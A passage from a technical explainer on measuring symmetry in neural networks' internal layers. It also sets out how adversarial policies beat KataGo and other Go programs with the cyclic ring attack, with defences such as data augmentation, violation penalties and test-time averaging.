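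With the better measure, Bruintjes and colleagues found that early layers contain many rotated copies of the same features. Training on digits in all four orientations had little effect on this except in the last layers. Randomly cropping the training images, which shifts their contents, made the middle and late layers more consistent under shifts. Narrow networks also scored higher than wide ones. The measure itself is unlikely to have produced that result, because its search for a best match favours wide networks, which have more channels that could match by chance.

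Of six large classifiers, a vision transformer had the most consistent features under rotation when measured near the output, after the network had averaged them over all locations. Its earlier layers were less consistent than those of the convolutional networks, so measuring only near the output would have given the wrong impression of the rest of the network.

### Fitting the map with SEIS

Matching channels one by one misses a feature that the network spreads over many channels or locations. It also works only for transformations that carry the grid onto itself, such as quarter turns. Fitting a map avoids both problems. Lenc and Vedaldi fitted linear maps in 2015, and *SEIS* (Lin, Farrahi and Cai, 2026) turned the idea into two scores, one for equivariance and one for invariance.

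They arrange a layer's activations in a table with one row for each location in the grid and one column for each combination of image and channel. A second table holds the activations for the transformed images. After keeping only the patterns that account for 99 percent of the variance in each table, they apply canonical correlation analysis. This method finds a weighting w₁ of the first table's rows and a weighting v₁ of the second's such that the two weighted sums correlate as strongly as possible, then a second pair w₂ and v₂, and so on. If ρᵢ is the correlation for pair i and there are r pairs, then

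equivariance score = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ

invariance score = (1/r) Σ ρᵢ |cos(wᵢ, vᵢ)|

The equivariance score is high if a linear map can recover one set of activations from the other. The invariance score is high only if the shared information also stays in the same locations.

The published formula for the second score compares wᵢ and vᵢ in coordinates that the method derives separately for each table. An exact quarter turn only reorders the rows, so those coordinates could come out identical and the turn would count as invariance. Converting wᵢ and vᵢ back to grid locations before comparing them would avoid this error.

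Lin and colleagues first tested the scores on activations they had transformed themselves. Unchanged activations scored close to 1 on both measures, and random ones scored close to 0. Shifted, rotated and rescaled activations kept an equivariance score above 0.85, but their invariance score dropped sharply.

They then measured ResNet-18, a convolutional network that classifies small photographs, using rotations of up to 15 degrees with slight shifts and changes of size. Equivariance was about 0.95 in the early layers and fell with depth, while invariance rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. Both profiles settled within the first 10 of 200 passes through the training data.

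Data augmentation raised both scores. In the deepest layers, equivariance was about 0.62 with augmentation and 0.45 without it, and invariance was 0.41 with augmentation and 0.28 without it. Evidently, a layer can keep more information about the image and keep more of it at the same location. But an invariance of 0.41 is still far from 1, so even the augmented network doesn't produce matching features at each location.

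The task and the architecture also affect the profile. A network that labels every pixel of an image has to restore the locations of objects in its final layers. U-Net, one such network, has connections that carry detailed early features directly to late layers, and its equivariance fell and then recovered. In a vision transformer, equivariance began at only 0.44, peaked at about 0.59 and ended at 0.47, while invariance never rose above about 0.06.

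### What small transformers learn

These scores measure how consistent a layer is, but they don't identify the computation that makes it consistent. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?*, Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for that computation in transformers with only about 51,000 weights. The networks classified point clouds, sets of points sampled from the surfaces of objects. One dataset had five shapes with different topology, including a sphere, a torus and two linked tori, and the other, ModelNet10, had objects in ten categories. The networks trained on a limited number of transformed copies of each object.

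The networks learned shifts, rotations and changes of scale from few copies. Combinations of these took more copies on ModelNet10, and transformations that distort angles were the hardest. A function that is exactly invariant to shifts and to rotations is also invariant to both together, so the difficulty with combinations must come from learning. Santos-Escriche and colleagues suggest that small errors compound and that the same weights have to serve several purposes.

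The networks also extrapolated, remaining largely invariant to rotations between 90 and 180 degrees after training on rotations below 90 degrees. Extrapolation was least reliable for shifts.

The explanation centres on attention, the step in which each point collects information from the others. Point i receives Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, where vⱼ is a vector computed from point j and the weights aᵢⱼ are positive and add up to 1. The network calculates these weights from scores of the form

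sᵢⱼ = xᵢᵀ B xⱼ

where xᵢ and xⱼ describe the two points and B is a learned matrix. If B is a multiple of the identity matrix, the score depends only on the lengths of the two vectors and the angle between them, and rotation changes neither. The network doesn't need to go that far. Adding the same amount to all of a point's scores leaves its weights unchanged, so only the differences between scores have to survive rotation. In a network trained on 16 rotated copies of each object, the attention weights for test objects hardly changed as the objects turned.

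For shifts, the first layer's attention concentrated on a single landmark point, often the same one in every shifted copy. A transformer adds the result of attention to the activations it already has, through a bypass called a residual connection. Here the two had opposite signs, so the addition worked as a subtraction. If a shift adds t to every point, the subtraction removes it:

(xᵢ + t) − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ(xⱼ + t) = xᵢ − Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ

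because the weights add up to 1. What remains is each point's position relative to the landmark. The argument takes for granted that the weights themselves don't change under the shift. The measurements support this, but the equation doesn't explain how the network achieves it.

A normalisation step largely removes changes of scale by bringing each point's activations to a standard size. The residual connection bypasses this step and reintroduces the original scale. In the second layer, the bypassing activations had less influence because the output of attention was larger.

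To test these explanations, the researchers trained simplified networks. A network with residual connections could both become invariant to shifts and classify the shapes, but one without them couldn't do both. A network made only of attention and normalisation learned invariance to scale. These experiments show which parts are enough to learn each symmetry, but they don't prove that the full networks depend on the same mechanisms.

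The team also trained networks on an equivariant task, predicting the direction perpendicular to an object's surface at each point. Attention is equivariant under rotation if its weights stay fixed and the vectors vⱼ turn with the object. The weights stayed nearly fixed. The matrix that produces the vectors lacked the form needed to turn them correctly for every possible input, but the vectors' lengths and angles barely changed on test objects. The network seems to have learned a rule that works for objects like those in its training data and may fail on others.

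### Sorting features by how they rotate

For rotations in space, a tester can analyse activations without fitting a map. Any quantity that depends on an object's orientation splits into standard components. Some stay constant, like an energy, and some turn like an arrow, as a force does. Others vary in more complicated ways. A whole number λ labels them, with 0 for constant components, 1 for arrows and higher numbers for finer dependence on angle. A second label records how a component behaves under reflection. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, split the activations t of a layer in this way:

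average of ‖t‖² over all orientations = Σ B_α

where B_α is the amount of component type α. The formula resembles splitting a sound into frequencies.

They applied it to PET, a transformer that predicts the energies of groups of atoms, the forces on them and the stress in a material. PET has no built-in rotational symmetry and learned it from randomly rotated examples. Its symmetry violations were small, with a median of 10 percent of the total error for energy, 31 percent for forces and 26 percent for stress. Yet the last hidden layer contained many components that were unnecessary for the outputs and that the final layer filtered out, as in the case of l + r and l + m.

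Domina and colleagues then refitted only that final layer, with a penalty for equivariance error. This helped little for most outputs, but for stress it halved the equivariance error while raising the overall error by less than 1 percent. That half of the violation came from how the final layer used its inputs.

Harder targets showed how a missing component can block learning. One target was a number that changes sign when the molecule is reflected, and the network can only build it by combining at least three arrows. The network made no progress for about 120 passes through the data. Then the required component appeared in several layers and the error fell steeply.

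Another target consisted only of components with λ = 8. PET failed to learn it in 2,000 passes and predicted values near zero. Its equivariance error still fell, because zero satisfies every symmetry of this kind. The network learned the target when the researchers added input features up to λ = 4 or λ = 8, but not when they added features only up to λ = 2. Because they changed only the input features before retraining, this is good evidence that the missing components caused the failure.

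The Lie derivative of Gruver and colleagues complements this analysis. Domina and colleagues explain that the chain rule divides an output's equivariance error among the layers, which shows where the error enters. The component amounts show what kinds of features each layer contains.

### Whether inner symmetry predicts accuracy

The evidence from image classifiers is limited. Bruintjes and colleagues found that accuracy correlated somewhat with how consistent the early and middle layers were when the image was shifted, but little with consistency under rotation. They tested only six models, which differed in many ways besides symmetry.

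Elhag, Raja and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance*, found a closer link in a model of molecules called TransIP. They added a term to the training loss that penalises inconsistent inner features:

‖h(gx) − T(g, h(x))‖²

Here h(x) is the network's internal description of the molecule x, and T is a small second network that learns how a rotation g should change h(x). The error remaining in T's predictions is the latent equivariance error. The researchers trained a model with 14 million weights on 1, 2 and 4 million molecules. From the smallest dataset to the largest, the latent equivariance error fell by 48 percent and the accuracy measures improved by 40 to 60 percent.

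The latent error tracked accuracy on every measure, but the comparison includes only three training runs, and more data could have improved both latent error and accuracy. Elhag and colleagues tried four strengths for the extra loss term and kept the best. Comparing the two across those four settings, on the same data, would have removed the effect of dataset size.

A second comparison comes closer to testing cause and effect. With 1 million molecules, the model with the extra term had an average force error of 255 millielectronvolts per ångström, compared with 600 for a model that relied on data augmentation alone. Both models had the same data and number of weights, so the difference came from the training method. Inner symmetry may not be the reason, though, because the extra term could help the network learn in other ways. With 4 million molecules, the two methods predicted energy about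 equally well, but the extra term still gave more accurate forces. The larger augmented models did worse than the small one, which suggests that five passes through the data were too few for them.

### When a score is misleading

A flexible map M can make a layer look equivariant even if the network doesn't use the symmetry. If x can in principle be recovered from h(x), a powerful enough M could reconstruct x, rotate it and compute h(gx) without error. This would work even for a network with random weights. A high equivariance score in an early layer may therefore mean only that the layer preserves the information in the image.

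Restricting M makes the test harder to pass. Besides using the flexible network T, Elhag and colleagues fitted a single orthogonal map, which can rotate and reflect the internal descriptions but can't stretch or erase anything. This one map accounted for much of the change that a rotation caused across different molecules. But they fitted it to only 100 molecules, and each description contains between 384 and 1,024 numbers, depending on the model's size. If each molecule supplied one description, even an orthogonal map could align two unrelated sets of 100 descriptions fairly well. Testing the map on molecules it wasn't fitted to would show whether its success came from the small sample.

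An untrained network is a useful baseline, since any score it also reaches can't be a result of training. The fitted maps should also combine the way the symmetries do. Four quarter turns return a board to its original orientation, so applying the quarter-turn map four times should return the original activations.

Every score, like the output measures, depends on the inputs used. Lin and colleagues' results for trained networks cover rotations of at most 15 degrees. The surface-direction network was consistent on its test objects, but this doesn't guarantee that it would be consistent on others. For a Go network, the tester should therefore also score the positions where the network's outputs disagree most.

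### Changing the activations

To find out whether an inconsistency affects the output, the tester has to change the activations and let the network finish its calculation. Let u stand for all the layers after the one under study, so that a Go network's value is u(h(x)). The tester replaces h(x) with M h(x), the activations that the rotated board would produce if the layer were exactly equivariant. The gap between the two values then splits into two parts:

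u(h(gx)) − u(h(x)) = [u(h(gx)) − u(M h(x))] + [u(M h(x)) − u(h(x))]

The first bracket is the effect of inconsistencies already present at this layer, and the second is what the later layers add. Suppose the network gives a position a value of 0.10 and its rotated version 0.60, and inserting M h(x) yields 0.15. Inconsistencies already present at this layer then account for 0.45 of the 0.50 gap, and the later layers add the other 0.05. If the layer has a large equivariance error but the first bracket is zero, the inconsistency does not affect the network's output.

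With this method, a poorly fitted M can produce activations that never occur in practice, and the later layers may respond to them oddly. If connections bypass the layer, the tester also has to replace the activations they carry.

Santos-Escriche and colleagues leave interventions of this kind to future work. Lin and colleagues made a simpler one in a vision transformer, which marks each patch of an image with numbers that encode its position. When they removed, shuffled or randomised these numbers in the trained network, the average equivariance score fell from 0.56 to between 0.45 and 0.47, so the numbers contribute to the symmetry of the inner layers. Recording the network's predictions for the original and transformed images in the same experiment would also show whether its answers depend on that symmetry.

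## The attack on Go programs and what symmetry has to do with it

KataGo easily beats the best human players, but it loses almost every game to a program that plays like a beginner. That program is an adversarial policy, which is trained to beat one particular opponent by exploiting its errors. The attack is relevant to symmetry for two reasons, although it doesn't involve turning the board. KataGo loses even though it evaluates positions in many orientations, and its network seems to have learned a rule that works for nearly every arrangement of connected stones but fails for large rings.

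### Chains and eyes

Connected stones of one colour form a chain. They share their liberties, so the opponent captures either the whole chain or none of it. An eye is an empty point that a chain surrounds. The opponent normally can't play there, because the new stone would have no liberties, but can if the eye is the chain's last liberty, since filling it captures the chain. A chain with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because the opponent can't fill either eye while the other is open.

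A chain without two eyes can still survive by connecting to a safe chain or by capturing some of the stones around it. When two chains are trying to capture each other, the one with more liberties usually wins. A strong player therefore has to judge both eyes and liberties, often many moves before a capture.

### Training an opponent for KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained the adversary with a method close to AlphaZero's. AlphaZero plays against itself and learns from the moves of both sides. The adversary instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. The researchers ran KataGo's network on whatever positions they needed but did not use its weights. The method would therefore also work on a program whose weights are secret, as long as the attacker can query its network.

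An ordinary Go program searches by using its own policy to predict its opponent's replies, but the adversary used KataGo's policy, which steered its search towards moves that KataGo would answer badly. The adversary did not simulate KataGo's own search, because that would have taken a lot of compute.

An adversary network with random weights has little chance of beating a strong opponent, so it is hard to start training it. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against an early, weak version of KataGo and moved on to later versions as it started to win. They then raised KataGo's search in steps, up to 131,072 visits per move.

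Their first adversary exploited the end of the game. Play stops when both sides pass, and this adversary got KataGo to pass while it was behind under the scoring rules in use. Wang and colleagues added a rule that kept KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and trained again. The second adversary found the cyclic attack, which captures a cyclic group of stones, meaning a chain that forms a closed ring around other stones. Its training took about 14 percent of the computation that had gone into KataGo's network. It also worked against KataGo without the added rule:

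| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The attack's win rate at ten million visits is based on only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 84 percent, though even 58 percent would be remarkable.

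The adversary plays Go at a novice's level. It finished with a rank of about 17 kyu after more than 2,300 games against the public on the KGS Go server, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it.

### How KataGo loses the ring

Wang and colleagues describe a typical game in which KataGo played black with 1,600 visits per move. The adversary opened badly, and KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90 percent before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began placing a few stones in one quarter of the board where they seemed unable to survive. KataGo surrounded them with stones that eventually joined into a ring.

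Starting at move 74, the adversary took more than 100 moves to surround the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move that, according to Wang and colleagues, someone who had played for only a few months might find. KataGo played elsewhere and lost the game because the adversary captured the ring.

In games like this, KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99 percent for most of the game. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture, long after KataGo could have prevented it.

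### Other programs and human players

The adversary also won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, another open-source program. It had not trained against either program, and its search still used KataGo's policy to predict their replies. These win rates are low, but a novice would normally win no games against such opponents.

The other networks may be no better than KataGo's at judging rings. David Wu, who created KataGo, gave ring positions directly to the networks of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, and found that all three misjudged the rings as badly as KataGo did. Programs differ in style, which may make a ring easier or harder to set up, but Wu thinks the adversary did better against KataGo mainly because it had trained against KataGo.

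People can also use the attack. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then played the strategy without a computer's help. The expert won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was the strongest program on KGS at the time. The expert won again after giving it nine handicap stones (extra stones placed before the game starts), and also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits. Other players have since used the attack against ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Because people can use it against different programs, the attack can't depend on one exact sequence of moves or on a pattern too intricate for a person to recognise.

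### How Go programs use the eight orientations

AlphaGo Zero used the board's symmetry in two ways. It trained on all eight orientations of each position, and it picked one orientation at random each time its search sent a position to the network. Errors specific to one orientation would then tend to cancel in the search's averages. Silver and colleagues explain that AlphaZero did neither because the same program also had to play chess and shogi, which lack these symmetries.

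According to its sample configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, KataGo randomises the orientation of the board by default when it runs the network during search. If the board is symmetric, KataGo searches only one of each set of equivalent moves. The file also contains a defence against mirror Go, a strategy in which one player copies the other's moves in reflection.

KataGo takes more care with the position in which it has to choose a move. Wang and colleagues report that by default it averages the policy for that position over several orientations:

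average policy(x) = (1/|S|) Σ g⁻¹ p(gx)

Here p is the network's policy, S is a random selection from the eight rotations and reflections, |S| is the number selected, and the sum runs over every g in S. Each policy is mapped back to the original orientation before it is averaged.

Averaging over the eight orientations can't remove an error they all share, and a symmetry test can't detect one. If the network rates a doomed ring at 0.98 or 0.99 in every orientation, the gaps are tiny, the average is still about 0.99, and KataGo still doesn't defend the ring.

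There is indirect evidence that the ring error is shared across orientations. In a search of thousands of visits, KataGo evaluates positions containing the ring in all orientations, and this averaging would heavily dilute an error confined to one or two of them. Wang and colleagues also tried a version of the adversary whose search took KataGo's averaging into account. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, it won no more often than the simpler version, which ignored the averaging. If KataGo's policy on these boards had depended strongly on orientation, predicting it more accurately should have helped. An easy direct test would be to run the network alone on all eight orientations of positions from lost games and compare the gaps between its outputs with the size of the error.

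### A count that fails on rings

Wu's explanation for the error starts from how information travels through a convolutional network. A three-by-three filter can move information only one step across the board per layer, so information about a large chain needs many layers to travel along it. An easy way to count the chain's liberties would be to pass partial counts from stone to stone. Each stone's point would send a neighbouring stone the number of liberties next to it, plus any counts received from its other neighbours.

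Take a row of four stones, A to D, with 2, 0, 1 and 2 liberties next to them. No liberty touches two of the stones, so the chain has five in all. Once the counts have travelled the length of the row, every point can work out the correct total:

| Stone | Its own liberties | Count from the left | Count from the right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
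| D | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |

The same rule works for any chain that branches like a tree, because only one route connects any two stones. Each liberty therefore reaches each stone once, and the counts stop changing when they reach the ends of the chain.

A ring has no ends, so the counts keep circulating. Suppose that 16 stones form the outline of a five-by-five square, again with five liberties in total. After 16 steps, the counts have gone all the way round in both directions, and each stone has received 5 from each direction. Adding its own liberties gives at least 10. After 32 steps the total is at least 20, although the chain still has only five liberties. A network that used this rule would treat a chain in serious danger as very safe.

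To count correctly, the network would have to track which liberties it had already included. Wu compares the error to a common programming mistake, in which code explores connected places without marking the ones it has visited. Such code works when the connections form a tree but goes wrong when they contain a loop.

Training does little to teach the network the more complicated method. Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, are common, and the network can recognise them by shape with only a few layers. Wu estimated that large rings that aren't already safe for some other reason probably occur in fewer than 0.1 percent of games. He was more than 70 percent confident that convolution and the scarcity of examples are the main reasons for the error, even if the details of the counting rule are wrong.

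### Testing the explanation

The best evidence that the ring itself matters comes from editing positions to open or close it. Wu found that KataGo's misjudgement disappears in many positions when an edit opens the ring, even if the stones inside remain surrounded. Wang and colleagues published two pairs of positions, one made by hand and one from a real game, in which changing the colour of one or two stones completes or breaks a ring. The change affects the score by at most one point and doesn't alter the best next moves, how many liberties any chain has or which chains can survive. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two positions in each pair very differently.

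This comparison is a metamorphic test, although the relation it checks isn't a symmetry of the game. It can expose a mistake that the program makes in all eight orientations of the board, because it changes the one feature that causes the mistake. But someone first has to suspect that rings are the cause, whereas the rotations and reflections follow from the rules.

Wang and colleagues also compared the network's activations on such pairs. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels differed across the whole board, and earlier layers had no comparable difference. As a control, they moved a stone in a position whose ring was already broken, and these channels no longer stood out. The same channels also differed between the original network and a later one trained on ring positions.

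These results connect the channels with rings, but they don't show that the channels count anything. Layer 26 may also only reflect a mistake made in earlier layers, since the network trained on ring positions began to differ markedly from the original around layers 21 and 22. To test whether these few channels cause the error, researchers could replace their activations on a ring position with those from the broken ring and check whether the evaluation becomes correct.

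The network's inputs make it harder to explain the attack as a simple miscount of liberties. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) lists input planes that mark every chain with one, two or three liberties. The network doesn't have to calculate these low numbers, so the counting rule could cause errors only for chains with four or more. Those errors may be enough to lose a game, since in one of the human expert's wins the ring was beyond saving while it still had several liberties. But KataGo often still predicts a win with high confidence until one move before the capture, when the input planes must already mark the ring as nearly out of liberties. A miscount of liberties alone doesn't easily explain this. The network may also count something else repeatedly, such as eyes, and the training positions that Wu later prepared varied both liberties and eyes.

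KataGo's network also has global pooling layers, which calculate the mean and maximum of a channel and pass the results to every point on the board at once. These values don't identify which stones belong to the same chain, so they wouldn't by themselves prevent a count from going round a ring twice.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested the role of convolution more directly by training a Go program built on a vision transformer. Attention connects all the points of the board in a single layer, so this network doesn't have to pass counts from neighbour to neighbour. The researchers estimated that the program reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits. At 65,536 visits, it still lost 78 percent of its games to an adversary adapted to it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5 percent of its games to the original adversary, which had trained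 only against KataGo.

So convolution can't be necessary for the error. The rest of Wu's explanation could still hold, because a transformer may learn the same incomplete rule if its training games almost never contain a large ring. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the most likely common cause. A program that only plays opponents with its own strengths and habits gains little from building a ring, and even less from learning to attack one.

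### Three defences

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include ring positions. Wu picked them by hand from the adversary's games, and about 0.08 percent of self-play games started from them. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent as players found more examples. The defence worked against the original adversary, which won none of 50 games against a May 2023 network using only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the defended networks, and it won 47 percent of games against the same network at 4,096 visits.

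Tseng and colleagues attacked later versions of KataGo and tested two more defences. One was nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, KataGo trained against the latest adversary in 18 percent of its games and against itself in the rest, and then the adversary trained against the improved KataGo. The other was the vision transformer. The table shows how well cyclic attacks worked against each.

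| Defence | Network | Visits | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions | KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Training on ring positions | KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions | KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of adversarial training | Final version | 65,536 | 42% |
| New architecture | Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows show that each defence left the program open to the same general kind of attack, but they can't be used to rank the defences, because the adversaries had different amounts of training. The defences did have some effect. A new adversary, trained with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the final version, beat that version in 81 percent of games at 512 visits but in only 4 percent at 4,096. The original adversary had no such difficulty against the undefended KataGo.

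Within the nine rounds, KataGo with 256 visits soon beat the adversary it was training against in more than 95 percent of games, and it usually kept beating the earlier ones. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, so covering every variant by training on one after another takes a lot of computing.

The variants differed mainly in the size and location of the ring and in the stones inside it. One adversary made a large, oblong ring, and another left only a minimal set of stones in the middle. The adversary that struggled at 4,096 visits surrounded an elongated ring with many stones that KataGo could capture on the next move. A person who understands the danger to one of these rings has little trouble with the others. KataGo's defence often didn't carry over from one ring to another, so it seems to have learned to recognise particular kinds of ring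 without learning a general method for judging them. Networks fail to generalise in a similar way when they learn to recognise some objects from every angle but can't do the same for others.

Training on rings also fails to fix other weaknesses. Against the December 2023 network, one adversary learned a "gift" attack that needs no ring. It led KataGo to give away two stones where the rule against repeating a board position then prevented KataGo from recapturing. The adversary won 91 percent of games against KataGo at 512 visits, but did less well when KataGo searched more.

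The latest network that Tseng and colleagues tested was from May 2024, so their results don't show whether KataGo's networks from 2025 and 2026 would resist a newly trained adversary. In February 2026, the website for KataGo's opening books announced a major expansion of its analysis of the 9-by-9 board, which corrected "various blind spots" and changed some positions from draws to wins or losses. These corrections provide little evidence about the cyclic attack, because the original adversary made its rings only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

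### Adding stones that shouldn't matter

Among studies of Go programs, *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* comes closest to a symmetry test. The researchers took positions from real games and added one or two stones that should have made no difference, inside territory that one side already controlled. The player to move stayed the same. If the extra stones are meaningless, the program should value both positions about the same, and a good move in the original position should still be good.

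The relation is only approximate. An extra stone can take away a liberty or help in a later fight, and unlike a rotation, the change can't be undone by a legal move. The researchers used KataGo at 800 visits as a referee and accepted a stone only if it changed the estimated chance of winning by at most 10 percentage points. To keep the referee from making the same mistake as the program under test, they also had it evaluate the move that had been best before the stone was added.

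They counted an attack on the value as successful if the program's estimate became wrong by at least 50 percentage points. An attack on the policy succeeded if the program chose a move that cost at least that much. On 19 games from AlphaGo Zero's training, adding up to two stones gave these results for KataGo:

| Visits | Games with a wrong value | Games with a losing move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
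| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 89% | 100% |
| 50 | 58% | 68% |

These percentages count a game as a success if the search found at least one failure, and an average game had about 600,000 altered positions, so they don't measure how often KataGo fails on a random position. The test shows that severe errors exist near ordinary positions, much as the genetic algorithm did for Leela's pawnless boards.

Three amateur players checked 100 of the examples. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90 percent of cases. When the network played without search, they could confirm every losing move as a mistake. With search, they could confirm only 70 percent, because the remaining errors were harder to see.

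The network's input includes the recent moves, and many of its policy errors came from relying too heavily on the last one. When a meaningless stone came last, the network could overlook an urgent move elsewhere that it would have found if the opponent's real threat had come last. Changing the order of recent moves without changing the stones on the board is nearly an exact symmetry, since the right move stays the same unless a ko or another rule about repeated positions is involved.

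The researchers used this symmetry to partly correct the error, averaging the network's policy for the actual order of recent moves with its policy for a changed order. This reduced the success rate of policy attacks on the network alone from 84 to 58 percent with one added stone, and from 100 to 89 percent with two. Averaging over rotations could not have corrected the error, because a rotation leaves the order of the moves unchanged. KataGo's configuration file also has settings meant to limit the influence of bad earlier moves. By default, they apply when KataGo analyses a position but not when it plays a game.

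Among the four programs in the study, the stronger ones had more robust policies, but not always more robust value estimates. Leela Zero's value estimates were more robust than those of the much stronger KataGo.

### When an error becomes an exploit

An opponent can exploit an error in a game program if they can reach a position that triggers it, the error makes the program choose a worse move, and search doesn't correct that move. Many errors that testers find fail at least one of these conditions.

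Positions with meaningless stones are hard to reach, and the researchers who constructed them had no way to steer a real game into one. Wang and colleagues add that the altered game record makes it look as if KataGo had just played a pointless move. An opponent who could force KataGo to play such moves would have much easier ways to win. The inconsistent chess boards without pawns have a similar limitation.

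KataGo helps build the ring because its individual moves look reasonable, and some are good. In one game, the human expert arranged the stones so that closing the ring was KataGo's best move. The expert and the adversary can also give up a great deal elsewhere on the board, since capturing the ring recovers the loss, so the attack can succeed even when KataGo starts with nine extra stones.

A wrong value is harmless if the program makes the right move anyway. An earlier version of the adversary attacked large chains that were nearly out of liberties. It beat KataGo's later networks when they played without search, but was less successful against a much weaker early network. Wang and colleagues concluded from the games that the early network was probably no better at judging the chains, but made more defensive moves when it was ahead, some of which happened to save the chain. The later networks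 used those turns to gain points elsewhere, so their misjudgement lost them the game.

A small amount of search defeats some attacks. The adversary that got KataGo to pass too early won every game against the network alone, but it won only 15 percent when KataGo used 8 visits and could no longer exploit KataGo at 32. Even a very short search shows that passing ends the game with a loss.

The ring requires KataGo to look further ahead. For ten games KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, Wang and colleagues found the last position in which it could still have won. KataGo preferred a winning move in two of the ten positions with 5,000 visits, and in eight with 500,000 visits. The adversary adapted when it trained against more search. In samples of 25 games, the average distance between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture of the ring grew from 6.4 to 8.4 moves. Wang and colleagues then took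 five positions from games KataGo had lost at one million visits and let it search each for one billion visits, but it chose a losing move in all five.

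## Ways to remove symmetry violations

Data augmentation and penalties for symmetry violations change how the network trains. Test-time averaging and canonicalisation add steps around an ordinary network, and an equivariant architecture changes the layers themselves. All of these methods remove only the part of an error that differs between orientations, so they probably wouldn't fix KataGo's misjudgment of ring-shaped groups of stones.

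### Data augmentation

At each training step, the program draws a batch of examples, transforms each by a randomly chosen symmetry, and adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the transformed versions. In Go it has to turn the target move along with the board, while the result of the game stays the same. Chen and colleagues show that this procedure minimises the loss averaged over each example's orbit:

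(1/n) Σᵢ (1/|G|) Σ_g L(θ, gxᵢ)

Here n is the number of examples, |G| is the number of symmetries in the group G, and L(θ, gxᵢ) is the loss of a network with weights θ on the transformed example and its target.

Clark and Storkey decided against augmentation because training on all eight versions of every Go position would have lengthened a four-day run to almost a month. Drawing one version of each position at random avoids this, since each pass through the data takes no longer than before. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014) used this method on 27.4 million positions in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. Their ten-layer network predicted 55 percent of expert moves in its training games and 54.5 percent in new ones, so it had memorised very little.

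Augmentation doesn't guarantee that a single network will be symmetric, and partial augmentation works less well. Using only the four rotations of a Go board splits the eight symmetric versions of each position into two sets of four, and no training example links one set to the other. With continuous rotations, augmentation is always partial because the program can sample only some of the angles.

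The transformation also has to be a true symmetry. Chen and colleagues prove that when the symmetry is only approximate, averaging makes the trained model less sensitive to the particular training sample but also biases the model. A network trained on shifted Go positions, for example, would learn to ignore the edge of the board.

### A penalty for violations

A developer can also add the violation itself to the loss:

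L(f(x), y) + λ ‖f(gx) − g f(x)‖²

The first term compares the output with the target y, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The network has to evaluate both x and gx, which roughly doubles the computation in a training step. The second term doesn't contain y, so the program can also apply it to positions whose right answer is unknown. TransIP, the model of molecules, used the same idea on its inner features.

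The penalty pulls the two outputs together regardless of which is more accurate. If a network gives a position the correct value of 0.60 and its rotated version 0.10, the penalty pulls both towards the middle. The penalty is zero when the output is constant, so a large λ can make the network less accurate. As with augmentation, small violations remain, and they may be larger on inputs unlike the training data.

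### Test-time averaging

The program runs the network on every version of the input, turns the outputs back and averages them:

f̄(x) = (1/|G|) Σ g⁻¹ f(gx)

This average is exactly equivariant for any network f. Replacing x with hx, where h is any member of the symmetry group, turns the terms into g⁻¹ f(ghx). If k = gh, then g⁻¹ = hk⁻¹, and k runs through the whole group as g does. The sum is therefore the original one with h applied to it, so f̄(hx) = h f̄(x).

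The argument fails if the program leaves out part of the symmetry group. For the Go network whose eight values were 0.10, 0.20, 0.10, 0.60, 0.20, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10, the full average is 0.20 however the board is rotated or reflected. An average of two versions chosen at random can range from 0.10 to 0.40, with a standard deviation of about 0.10. With four versions, the standard deviation is still about 0.06.

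Averaging over all eight symmetries of a Go position takes eight network evaluations, so a search visits about an eighth as many positions in the same time. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) uses averaging for Connect Four and Hex, but augmentation for Othello and 9-by-9 Go. This may be because averaging takes only two evaluations per position in Connect Four and Hex, instead of eight. Connect Four has only a left-right reflection, and Hex, with the colours fixed, has only a half turn.

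### Canonicalisation

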